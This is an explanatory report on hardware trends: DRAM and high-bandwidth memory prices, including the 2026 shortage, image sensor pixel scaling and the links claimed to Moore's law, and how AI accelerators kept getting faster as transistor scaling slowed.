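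From 1974 to 1999, memory prices fell by a factor of about 140,000. They fell more slowly from 1985 to 1995, a period of trade disputes between the United States, Europe and the Asian memory makers, and Flamm attributes much of the slowdown to those disputes. After the disputes passed, prices fell as fast as before.

The flat prices after 2011 have lasted much longer. According to Patel and colleagues, DRAM cost around $3 per gigabyte when 16-gigabit chips reached high volume in 2016, rose to nearly $5, and was back at about $3 in 2024. If prices had kept falling by 30 percent a year from 2016, a gigabyte would have cost about 17 cents in 2024. (The article also describes a tenfold price fall over a decade, which is hard to reconcile with its own dollar figures.)

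The Korean export price of flash memory fell 12.7 percent a year from 2011 to 2016, so it halved over a period when the DRAM index rose by 12 percent. The bank's index of Korean producer prices shows a smaller fall for flash, 5.8 percent a year, and nearly flat DRAM prices.

### How high-bandwidth memory is built

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of DRAM cell in a different package. Manufacturers stack DRAM dies on a base die containing control circuits and connect them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits right beside the processor, where there is room for many more connections than on a circuit board. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 16 for a typical phone memory chip, and the current generation, HBM4, has 2,048. Moving a bit also takes about a fifth as much energy as in ordinary memory modules. AI chips need this bandwidth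 because their arithmetic speed has grown faster than the rate at which memory can supply data.

In 2024, HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, the standard DRAM for PCs and servers. An HBM die is about twice as large as a DDR5 die of the same capacity because its vertical wires and extra connections take up space, so a wafer yields about half as many bits.

Stacking adds to the cost because one bad connection can ruin a whole stack. If each die has a 99 percent chance of being attached correctly, a stack of 12 works 89 percent of the time (0.99^12). At 97 percent per die, that falls to 69 percent. Patel and colleagues estimate that HBM made up at least half the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, and at least 60 percent for its successor.

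Memory per AI chip has still grown quickly. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 16 gigabytes and its B300 of 2025 has 288, an 18-fold increase and a doubling every 2.2 years:

| Chip | Stacks | Dies per stack | Gigabytes per die | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 GB |
| B300 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 288 GB |

Using more dies multiplied capacity by six, while putting more bits on each die multiplied it by only three, so capacity per die doubled every 5.7 years. Adding dies will not help for long unless the packages also get larger. In *Towards Memory Specialization*, Li, Abdurraman and colleagues (2025) expect packaging cost and complexity to stop stacks from growing beyond 20 dies, and the tallest stacks in their comparison already have 16.

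### The price rise since 2025

The contract price of a 16-gigabit (2-gigabyte) DDR5 chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November, according to 박 (2026), in *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다*. The November price is $25.50 per gigabyte, about 8.5 times the 2024 price.

Most of the increase came in 2026. *The Kernel's Write* (2026), a paper on using cheaper memory in servers, reports that prices of mainstream memory modules roughly doubled in the first quarter. Contract prices then rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, and were expected to rise another 20 percent in the fourth, according to figures relayed by 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). If the fourth-quarter forecast holds, these increases together multiply the price by about six.

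Many large customers paid less than that. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports market researcher TrendForce's estimates that DRAM makers' total revenue grew by only 24.5 percent in the third quarter and that long-term contracts with price caps cover nearly half of all purchases. TrendForce also expects a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM.

Demand from AI data centers is the main cause. They need HBM for AI chips, ordinary DRAM for servers and flash for storage. Each gigabyte of HBM takes factory capacity that could make about two gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) describes manufacturers moving capacity from phones and PCs to servers, and phone makers cutting production partly because memory is so expensive.

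This shift may explain two forecasts that seem to conflict. TrendForce expects total bits shipped to keep growing, but *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two to three quarters. Both could be right if Han's sources mean the supply left for smaller customers.

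The shortage has nearly eliminated HBM's price premium. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. DDR5 now costs $3.19 per gigabit, so HBM4 would cost 0.9 to 1.7 times as much as DDR5 does today. A wafer yields half as many bits of HBM as of DDR5, so HBM would have to sell for at least twice as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer. Manufacturers now have a reason to make less HBM or charge more for it, and either would make AI chips more expensive.

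TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while their total spending grows by 50 percent. The 2027 share looks too high, because it implies that spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by 9 percent (1.5 × 0.32 / 0.53 = 0.91) during a construction boom.

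### A shortage on top of a slower trend

Memory prices have always moved in cycles, because demand can jump within months while a new factory takes years to build. In 1993 Windows PCs needed about four times as much DRAM as earlier models, and the leading makers' gross margins rose well above 50 percent. Companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices then fell by more than 60 percent. In 2010 the contract price of a 2-gigabyte module dropped from $46.50 to about $25 within the year. (Patel and colleagues list the product as "2Gb", read here as 2 gigabytes because $46.50 for a 2-gigabit chip would mean $186 per gigabyte.) On that reading, and without adjusting for inflation, a gigabyte in November 2026 costs slightly more than at the 2010 peak.

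Past booms peaked within one or two years. Patel and colleagues expect this one to last longer, and TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent. Much depends on AI spending. The Bank of Korea warned in November that a change in US AI investment could hurt Korea's chip industry and wider economy (The Korea Times, *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain*, 2026).

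Ending the shortage would not bring back the old trend. In the 1990s, each bit was also getting much cheaper to make, so the price index in late 1999 was 95 percent below its level in early 1995. A fall from $25.50 to $3 would be almost as large, at 88 percent, but would only return DRAM to its 2016 price. *The Kernel's Write* likewise distinguishes a price spike, which new factories may end, from a plateau in cost per bit, which they will not end.

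Li and colleagues and Dayo and colleagues both describe DRAM costs as flat for a decade or more, but their papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent evidence of a complete plateau. Manufacturers' costs are also hard to infer from prices, because the industry shrank from more than 20 producers in the mid-1990s to three with over 95 percent of the market. If bits per wafer double every four to five years and a wafer costs no more to process, the cost per bit falls by 13 to 16 percent a year. Newer processes do cost more, so the true decline is probably smaller. Even a decline of 16 percent a year would be only about half the rate at which DRAM prices fell from 1999 to 2005.

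## Have camera pixels and other sensors kept pace?

From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, the number of camera pixels a dollar could buy doubled roughly every two years, much like the transistor count of a processor. Pixel counts have grown more slowly since then, and the leading phone sensors have stayed at 200 million pixels since 2021.

The first digital camera on the market, the Cromemco Cyclops of 1975, took pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, as Nahalingam and Katehi (2023) recount in *A Review of the Recent Developments in the Fabrication Processes*. Its sensor was a 1-kilobit memory chip adapted to detect light, with one memory cell per pixel. By 2021, the pixel count had risen from 1,024 to 200 million, which is 17.6 doublings, or one every 2.6 years. Assuming no further increase through 2026, the average is one doubling every 2.9 years.

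### How a sensor turns light into numbers

An image sensor is a silicon chip with a grid of pixels. Each pixel contains a photodiode, which collects the electrons that incoming light knocks loose during the exposure. A transistor then moves the charge to a small storage node, and another transistor turns it into a voltage. An analog-to-digital converter measures the voltage and outputs a number. Most pixels sit under a red, green or blue filter, so software estimates the two missing colors from neighboring pixels.

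This design is called a CMOS sensor. Many earlier cameras used charge-coupled devices, which Intel had tried as memory in the 1970s. These devices pass the charge from pixel to pixel until it reaches the edge of the chip, which is slower and takes more power.

Smaller transistors improve the converters and digital circuits. They also leave more room in each pixel for the photodiode, but they don't make the photodiode itself better at catching light. Designers save more room by letting neighboring pixels share transistors. Without sharing, pixels could not usefully get smaller than about 3 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), according to *Rethinking Image Sensor Noise for Forensic Advantage* (2018).

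### Hendy's law

Barry Hendy of Kodak Australia divided the pixel counts of Kodak's digital cameras by their recommended Australian retail prices. On a logarithmic chart, the results from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s lie close to a straight line, and the trend became known as Hendy's law. People usually quote it without a doubling time, but the launch prices of other cameras give a rough estimate of one.

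Apple's QuickTake 100 of 1994, which Kodak built, had 307,200 pixels and cost $749. In late 2003 a new 8-megapixel camera cost $999, according to Wiley (2003), in *Digital Photography*, a personal web page with charts of camera launch prices:

1994: 307,200 / 749 ≈ 410 pixels per dollar

2003: 8,000,000 / 999 ≈ 8,000 pixels per dollar

This is a 20-fold rise in about nine and a half years, or a doubling every 2.2 years. The result depends heavily on the choice of cameras. Kodak's professional DCS 460 had 6.2 million pixels in the mid-1990s but cost $28,000, or about 220 pixels per dollar. Starting from that camera gives a doubling time of about a year and a half, but the DCS 460's sensor was far larger and more expensive than a consumer camera's.

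Wiley fitted an exponential curve to the launch prices and predicted that the price per pixel would fall at least eightfold between 2004 and 2010. That is a halving every two years or less, close to the rate for the two consumer cameras. The forecast relied on data with large gaps, because many models had no recorded launch price.

Pixels per dollar is also an odd measure of value. The price of a camera includes the lens, the screen and the body, and doubling the pixels doesn't double the quality of the picture. The photographer Dan Wells argued in *Moore's Law and Digital Photography*, a 2009 exchange of essays, that a large sensor costs about the same to make whatever its resolution, so a new 3-megapixel camera with a large sensor would hardly be cheaper than one with more pixels. Sensor makers can therefore raise pixels per dollar just by dividing the same piece of silicon more finely.

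### Pixel counts and sensor prices since 2000

Wells also listed the generations of single-lens reflex cameras, the larger type with interchangeable lenses. They had 3 megapixels in 2000, 6 in 2003–2004, 10 in 2005–2006 and 24 by 2009, a doubling about every three years. The 24-megapixel camera also had a larger sensor than the others, a size known as full frame (36 by 24 millimeters). Sony reached 61 megapixels on a full-frame sensor in 2019, only 1.3 doublings in ten years.

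Prices for the sensors themselves stopped falling around 2010. The figures below are averages over all CMOS image sensors, from cheap laptop cameras to expensive phone cameras, without any adjustment for inflation:

| Year | Average price per sensor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | just over $5 | IC Insights |
| 2009 | $2.35 | IC Insights |
| 2010 | $2.54 | IC Insights |
| 2019 (forecast) | $2.54 | IC Insights |
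| 2023 | $3.21 | Yole Group |

The first three prices appear in Carbone's *Demand Rises for CMOS Image Sensors as Price Falls*. The last two are total sales divided by units, based on figures from I-Connect007's *CMOS Image Sensors Stay on Stairway to Record Revenues* and from the market researcher Yole Group. The average price fell about 9 percent a year from 2003 to 2010, stayed flat for the next nine years, and then rose.

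Pixels may have kept getting cheaper. Like list prices for processors, these averages don't adjust for quality, and they don't include pixel counts, so they can't show how fast the price per pixel fell. At least some of the recent increase reflects better products. TechInsights' *Market Data* (2025) attributes rising prices for phone sensors to demand for large, high-resolution models.

### A small pixel catches little light

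Photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects 10,000 of them on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about the square root of that number, 100. The signal is then 100 times as strong as the noise. A pixel half as wide has a quarter of the area and collects 2,500 photons on average. That count varies by about 50, so the signal is 50 times as strong as the noise. Better transistors can reduce the noise from the electronics, but they can't reduce this variation, which comes from the light itself.

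*Rethinking Image Sensor Noise for Forensic Advantage* put the practical minimum size of a pixel at about 1 micrometer, and concluded that the manufacturing process does not set this limit. Samsung has since reached 0.5 micrometers, which fits four times as many pixels into the same area. Pixels could shrink past the limit because pictures get noisier gradually as pixels get smaller, and there are ways to compensate.

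### The lens blurs what small pixels could resolve

Light spreads out when it passes through the opening of a lens, an effect called diffraction. Even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small spot, whose diameter is

2.44 × wavelength × f-number

where the f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. Photographers often choose a higher f-number to get more of a scene in focus, but this also makes the spot larger.

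In July 2009 Ray Maxwell argued in the photography magazine Luminous Landscape that full-frame cameras were already very near this limit, so Moore's law would improve their processing chips but not their pixel counts. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied there that a full-frame camera could use 50 megapixels up to f/6.4, 100 megapixels up to f/4.6 and 275 megapixels up to f/2.8. Maxwell accepted the physics but answered that he usually shot at f/8 or f/11, so the two disagreed mostly about how people take photographs. The number of useful pixels falls with the square of the f-number, so by Myhrvold's figures Maxwell's settings support only about 33 and 17 megapixels.

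Others in the exchange thought processing could get around the limit. Harold Merklinger sharpened a photo taken at f/16 until it looked much like one taken at f/5.6, though this added noise. Dan Seligson, who had worked on chip printing at Intel, pointed out that factories were printing 40-nanometer features with 193-nanometer light. The comparison with chip printing is weak because a camera has to record whatever is in front of it, while chip engineers know the pattern in advance and can design the mask and light source around it.

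Phones have gone well past Myhrvold's limit. Myhrvold's figures allow a spot slightly more than two pixels wide. A typical main phone lens, at around f/1.7, focuses green light with a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometers to a spot 2.3 micrometers wide, which covers the width of more than four of Samsung's smallest pixels. By Myhrvold's standard, a sensor with 200 million pixels of 0.5 micrometers can record about as much detail as one with 40 million larger pixels. The extra pixels still have some use, because each pixel records only one color and blue light makes a smaller spot, but the picture still has far less than 200 megapixels of detail.

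### How makers kept shrinking the pixel

In early CMOS sensors, light had to pass through a layer of metal wiring to reach the photodiode, and the metal reflected some of it away. Sony flipped the sensor so that light enters from the other side, with the photodiode directly under the color filter. This design is known as back-side illumination.

In 2012 Sony proposed putting the pixels on one layer of silicon and the logic circuits on another underneath. Makers can then choose a different node for each layer, and the logic no longer takes space from the pixels. Nahalingam and Katehi describe a three-layer Sony sensor from 2017 with pixels made at 90 nm, a layer of DRAM at 30 nm and logic at 40 nm. The DRAM lets the sensor read its pixels at 120 frames a second, four times as fast as it can output the data, so fast-moving objects look less distorted. A later design moves most of each pixel's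 transistors to a second layer, leaving more room for the photodiodes.

At these sizes, designers also have to stop light and charge from leaking into the next pixel. Light doesn't behave like straight rays inside such small structures, so *FDTD-based optical simulations methodology for CMOS image sensors pixels architecture* (2023) simulates it as waves. Samsung's 0.5-micrometer pixel has deep trenches around it and two transfer gates instead of one. According to Samsung's *Inside ISOCELL HP5*, the second gate lets a pixel hold up to 66 percent more charge.

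In dim light, the sensor combines neighboring pixels, a method called binning. Samsung's 200-megapixel sensor can merge groups of four pixels to make a 50-megapixel picture, or groups of 16 to make a 12.5-megapixel one, which has only slightly more pixels than a picture from a good 2006 camera. Merging 16 pixels collects 16 times as much light per output pixel and makes the signal four times as strong relative to the photon noise. In bright light, the sensor can keep all its pixels, so a picture taken at 4x zoom still has 12.5 megapixels (200/16).

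### Phone sensors in 2026

Samsung's first 200-megapixel sensor, in 2021, had pixels 0.64 micrometers wide. Its 2025 model was the first with 0.5-micrometer pixels, according to Samsung's *What Defines a True 200-Megapixel Experience?* Pixel density therefore rose 64 percent in four years, a doubling time of about 5.6 years. A 0.5-micrometer pixel covers the area of at least 30 transistors on Nvidia's B200, so transistor size is not the main obstacle to shrinking pixels.

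In 2026 other companies matched Samsung's pixel size, but resolution stayed at 200 megapixels. The Chinese maker SmartSens released a 200-megapixel sensor with 0.5-micrometer pixels in June, according to TechInsights' *SmartSens Brings 0.5µm 200MP Smartphone Image Sensor to Market, Challenging Samsung* (2026). Samsung's newest model, the ISOCELL HPC, also has 200 megapixels, as Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung unveils 200MP image sensor as Oppo targets first adoption*.

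Sony sells a 200-megapixel sensor, but two of the sensors it announced in 2026 have 50 megapixels. One, the LYTIA L910, has an extra capacitor in each pixel to catch charge that would otherwise overflow, so it can record bright and dark areas in a single exposure (Simons, 2026, *Sony's latest camera sensor could take the ultimate sunset photos*). WinFuture's *Sony* (2026) describes the other, the LYTIA 720, as a sensor for low light. In its *2026 Sensor Outlook Report*, TechInsights had expected such a shift from smaller pixels to more capable ones.

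Sony earned about half of all CMOS image sensor revenue in 2025, helped by larger sensors and stacked designs, according to Yole Group figures in Knoll's *Sony Extends its Leading Position as China Overtakes South Korea* (2026). Yole Group warns that the memory shortage could raise costs for sensor makers, because some stacked sensors contain memory and sensor makers compete with memory makers for wafers.

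### Motion sensors

Phones and cars also contain accelerometers, which measure changes in motion, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. A typical accelerometer has a tiny silicon weight on springs, and its circuits detect how far the weight moves. Shrinking the weight weakens the signal, much as shrinking a photodiode does.

The average price of a semiconductor sensor fell from $0.66 in 2010 to $0.40 in 2015, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor Sensor Sales Keep Hitting New Records Amid Price Erosion* (2016). This category includes motion, pressure and magnetic sensors but not cameras. The price fell by about 9.5 percent a year, a rate that halves it in seven years, while shipments grew by 20.5 percent a year. IC Insights attributes the lower prices to competition and to demand for very cheap sensors in new products. It forecast an average price of $0.29 for 2020.

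These averages mix many kinds of sensor and don't account for accuracy. They show that sensors became cheap enough to put in almost everything, but not the price of a fixed level of performance.

### Are sensors "strongly linked" to Moore's law?

Progress in sensors and camera pixels is linked to chip manufacturing in general, although popular accounts often call it "strongly linked" to Moore's law. Sensors benefit from the chip industry's equipment and methods. Carbone reports, for example, that moving sensor production from 200- to 300-millimeter wafers helped push prices down. But sensor makers mostly don't use the latest nodes, so pixels don't depend on the latest transistors.

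Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *CamJ*, surveyed the image sensors presented at a leading chip conference from 2000 to 2022. Sensors began to fall behind the newest nodes around 2000, and the gap has widened since. They now commonly use 65 nm processes, which Intel reached in 2006, or older ones. The nodes used for sensors shrank at almost the same rate as the pixels, but this may not be evidence for a strong link. Ma and colleagues explain that pixels have to stay fairly large to catch light, so sensor makers have no need for much smaller transistors.

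Moore's law matters much more directly for sensors that can detect single photons, an ability that makes them useful for measuring distance with light. Their pixels need more circuitry, and *A megapixel time-gated SPAD image sensor for 2D and 3D imaging applications* (2019) names the number and size of the transistors as the main obstacle to making the pixels smaller.

Moore's law is most closely linked to the processing that happens after the sensor has measured the light. A phone has to work out the missing colors, reduce noise and sharpen the picture, and faster processors made it practical to do this for many more pixels. Samsung says a 200-megapixel photo takes under two seconds to process on average, depending on the phone's processor. Even Maxwell agreed that Moore's law would keep improving image processing in cameras.

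Some of the similarity is probably a coincidence, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same decade look closely related on a chart. Camera prices also had other reasons to fall, such as mass production. Image sensor shipments grew 45 percent in 2005, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Image sensor sales will cross $7 Billion in 2006 despite price erosion*. The years since then are a better test because the two trends separated. The record transistor count for a GPU package nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, while the leading phone sensors have stayed at 200 megapixels since 2021. "Strongly linked" is therefore fair for image processing but wrong for the number and size of pixels.

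### What sensors contribute to AI

Cameras and other sensors supply data that companies can use to train AI models. They also create demand for chips, since a car or robot needs a processor to interpret what its cameras record, but neither the data nor the demand adds computing power.

Some sensors, such as Sony's IMX500, contain a small AI processor. Ma and colleagues estimate that sending one byte out of a sensor takes about 100 times as much energy as moving it between stacked layers. A sensor that recognizes objects itself can save energy by sending a few bytes instead of a 6-megabyte image. If the processor shares a die with the pixels, however, its older transistors waste much of the energy saved, and algorithms that need a lot of computation benefit little. Stacking the processor and pixels on separate dies lets the processor use a newer manufacturing process, so the computing power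 still comes from better logic transistors rather than better pixels.

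## How have AI chips kept improving as transistor scaling slowed?

AI chips have sped up much faster than transistors have shrunk. From 2007 to 2025, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled about every year and a half, while transistor density has recently doubled only about every three years. Chip makers made up the difference by putting more silicon in each package, adding circuits that only multiply matrices, using numbers with fewer bits and supplying more power, though some of these gains can't be repeated.

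Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them is most of the work in training or running an AI model. The job splits into a huge number of separate multiplications and additions, so a GPU with thousands of simple arithmetic units gets through it much faster than a CPU with a few complex cores. Engineers state the speed in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second on decimal-type numbers. A chip's peak speed is

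arithmetic units × operations per unit in each clock cycle × clock cycles per second

Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, so most of the growth since then has come from the first two terms.

### Nvidia's record since 2007

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers. Kenneth Flamm, who built one of the processor price indexes, is a co-author. The earliest chip, the C870 of 2007, had a peak speed of 0.35 trillion FLOP/s. The latest, the B300 of 2025, reaches 2,250 trillion with 16-bit numbers. They fitted an exponential trend to each specification:

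| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit speed, GPUs with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 years |
| 64-bit speed, GPUs with few 64-bit units | 20% | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price, not adjusted for inflation | 15% | 5.03 years |
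| Rated power | 5% | about 15 years |

AI mostly uses 16-bit or shorter numbers, while many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers. Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read data from its memory.

The speeds are theoretical peaks from Nvidia's documents. They assume a clock frequency that the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot, so real programs run slower. The prices are less reliable, because Nvidia rarely announces an official price for these GPUs and large customers negotiate their own. The price trend therefore covers only 68 of the 102 GPUs.

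The trend for the best GPUs also differs from the average. For the fastest GPU each year with a known launch price, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.32 years, but launch prices rose 23 percent a year and power rose 9 percent. Buyers therefore got some of the extra speed by paying more per chip.

### Why other estimates are lower, and Huang's law higher

Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that 16-bit speed grew 36 percent a year instead of 62. Over 18 years, growth of 36 percent a year multiplies speed about 250-fold, while 62 percent multiplies it about 6,100-fold.

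One reason for the gap is the choice of chips. Rahman used a database from Epoch AI, a research institute. The database includes any GPU or similar chip that developers have used to train a notable AI model or that a major cloud company rents out for AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this selection gives rarely used chips as much weight as the Nvidia GPUs used for most AI work.

The other reason is that the two studies treat special circuits for AI differently. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits until 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the GPUs' 32-bit speed for earlier years. In 2017 Nvidia added units that multiply whole matrices, and they used the speed of those units from then on. Rahman excluded matrix units from the main trend and described them as an additional improvement. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit circuits and matrix units together raised speed roughly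 tenfold, which would explain most of the 24-fold difference between the two trends.

Either choice is reasonable, depending on the purpose. The faster rate better describes how much Nvidia's chips improved, but using it to forecast future improvement requires assuming that new features as valuable as the matrix unit will keep appearing.

The economist Martin Baily and colleagues estimate an even lower rate, 23 percent a year for 32-bit speed, because their data mixes data-center GPUs with those for laptops and games and leaves out matrix units. AMD's data-center GPUs have improved faster than Nvidia's. AMD's best had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best in 2017 but was 12 percent faster in 2025, so AMD's growth factor over those years was nearly six times Nvidia's.

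Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the best-known claim of faster progress. According to an earlier Epoch AI study, its original wording was "25x improvement every 5 years", or a doubling every 1.1 years. In 2024 Huang presented a new version, a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. The new figure comes from comparing the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations per second, with the B200 of 2024, which performs 20,000 trillion.

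The two figures describe different calculations. The P100's speed is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers, which makes the B200 look four times as fast. The B200's figure also assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip, which doubles it again. Without these two advantages, the gain is

20,000 / (4 × 2 × 19) ≈ 130-fold

That is still a doubling every 1.1 years, compared with every 1.43 years in Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend. The comparison starts a year before Nvidia introduced matrix units, so it averages their whole benefit over eight years instead of 18.

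### Matrix units

An ordinary GPU arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in each clock cycle, which counts as two operations. Nvidia's first matrix units, called Tensor Cores, each multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third. The result has 16 entries, each requiring four multiplications and four additions, so each unit did 128 operations per cycle.

Much of the benefit comes from needing fewer instructions and fetching less data. One instruction starts all 128 operations, and the unit fetches each number once and uses it four times. Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), take this further. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 TPU whose matrix units each have a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers. Numbers pass from one multiplier to the next, and the grid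 does 32,768 operations per cycle.

A company can switch from ordinary units to matrix units only once. Both companies have since made their matrix units bigger, but that takes more transistors. Part of a very large unit also goes unused whenever a program's matrices are smaller than the unit's grid.

Nvidia made room for some of its AI circuits by removing circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit speed of its best GPUs peaked in 2022, and its B300 has so few 64-bit units that AMD's best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic. This source of gains is nearly used up because little 64-bit circuitry is left to remove.

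### Shorter numbers

A number format divides its bits among a sign, an exponent that sets the number's size, and a fraction that sets its precision. The standard 32-bit format has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Google's 16-bit format, BF16, keeps all 8 exponent bits but has only 7 fraction bits, because Google found that a wide range of values matters more than precision for AI models.

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication on paper, with every digit of one number multiplying every digit of the other. The 32-bit format needs 24 × 24 = 576 small products and BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64, counting a leading 1 that both formats leave out and the circuit puts back. Shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to move. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed.

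By 2025, the default was to train AI models with 16-bit numbers and run them with 8-bit integers, according to Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*. They also report some good results from training with 8 and even 4 bits.

A 4-bit format can represent only 16 different values, and it can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1 bit. If each halving doubled the speed, chips would become at most four times faster. The real gain would probably be smaller, because software already has to do extra work to keep calculations with such short numbers accurate.

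Skipping zeros has a similar limit. Nvidia's GPUs since 2020 can double their peak speed if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, but many models don't have zeros in that pattern.

### More silicon and more power

A rough calculation suggests that extra transistors still account for most of the growth. Doubling every 1.43 years gives 12.6 doublings in 18 years. If Nvidia's transistor counts doubled every two years, as those of record chips did, the extra transistors supplied nine of those doublings. The remaining 3.6 amount to a 12-fold gain, close to the tenfold gain that Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute to 16-bit circuits and matrix units.

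Google's training TPUs are a useful check because they have had 16-bit matrix units from the start. Jouppi and colleagues report a peak speed of 46 trillion FLOP/s in 2017, with 16-bit numbers, and 4,614 trillion in 2025 for a TPU called Ironwood, with 8-bit numbers. The 100-fold increase breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 2 |
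| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| Denser transistors | up to about 10 |
| Everything else, including larger dies and higher clock speeds | at least 2.5 |

The density figure is an assumption. Google's 2017 chip used a 16 nm process, and TSMC's transistor density rose about tenfold from 16 nm to 3 nm.

Jouppi and colleagues argue that TPUs have overcome the "accelerator wall", a 2019 claim that most gains after a specialized chip's first generations come from Moore's law. Their main evidence is that a complete TPU supercomputer became 3,600 times as fast in eight years. But the newer machine has 36 times as many chips, so each chip is only 100 times as fast. By the rough breakdown above, denser transistors account for the largest part of that gain, which fits the accelerator wall better than their argument.

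Extra dies and denser transistors can both add speed again, but only at the rising cost and slower pace of recent years.

GPU power use has risen from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300. A standard server expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, so faster GPUs need special connections. Google has cooled its training TPUs with liquid since 2018. Chip power has no fixed limit, but each increase makes cooling harder and raises the electricity bill. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that GPUs will keep improving at past rates, because the gains from using numbers with fewer bits and multiple dies may soon shrink.

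### When the chip has to wait for data

Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, and memory bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The C870 could read 76.8 gigabytes a second and used 32-bit numbers, which take up four bytes each. Nvidia's newest GPUs in the dataset read 7,700 gigabytes a second, and a 16-bit number takes up two bytes. To stay busy, a chip has to perform this many operations on each number it reads:

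2007: 0.35 trillion / (76.8 billion / 4) ≈ 18

2025: 2,250 trillion / (7,700 billion / 2) ≈ 580

Some tasks come nowhere near 580. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, and stores each in 16 bits. That is 140 gigabytes. To produce the next word for a single user, the chip reads every weight once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition:

reading the weights: 140 gigabytes / 7,700 gigabytes per second ≈ 18 milliseconds

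arithmetic: 140 billion operations / 2,250 trillion per second ≈ 0.06 milliseconds

The arithmetic units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would take almost as long to produce the word.

Companies reduce this waste by serving many users together, so the chip reads each weight once for all of them. In this example, reading and arithmetic take equally long with about 290 users. This calculation ignores the separate data that the chip stores for each conversation, which also uses bandwidth. Training wastes less because the chip processes many words at once. Shorter numbers help with both problems. For example, 8-bit weights would take only 9 milliseconds to read.

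The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth would be wider without high-bandwidth memory, which more than doubled the bandwidth of Nvidia's data-center GPUs when it arrived in 2016. Even so, the ratio of 16-bit speed to bandwidth has grown 32 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. The gap has also widened in Google's TPUs, whose 16-bit speed rose 50-fold from 2017 to 2025 while their bandwidth rose only about tenfold.

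Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress, because it leaves out part of what makes a new chip useful. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips, adjusted for inflation, grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

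The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip. For each quarter, Epoch divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, so a chip that sells in large numbers counts for more. The average can therefore jump when buyers switch to a newer model. In the last quarter of 2024, buyers spent $19.6 billion on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and $7.7 billion on the newer GB200, which offered almost twice as much performance per dollar. In the next quarter, they spent $8.7 billion on the older chips and $19.8 billion on the GB200. This shift raised the average for these chips by a third in three months, although none of them had become faster.

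This is why performance per dollar grew unevenly. It rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as most of the spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200.

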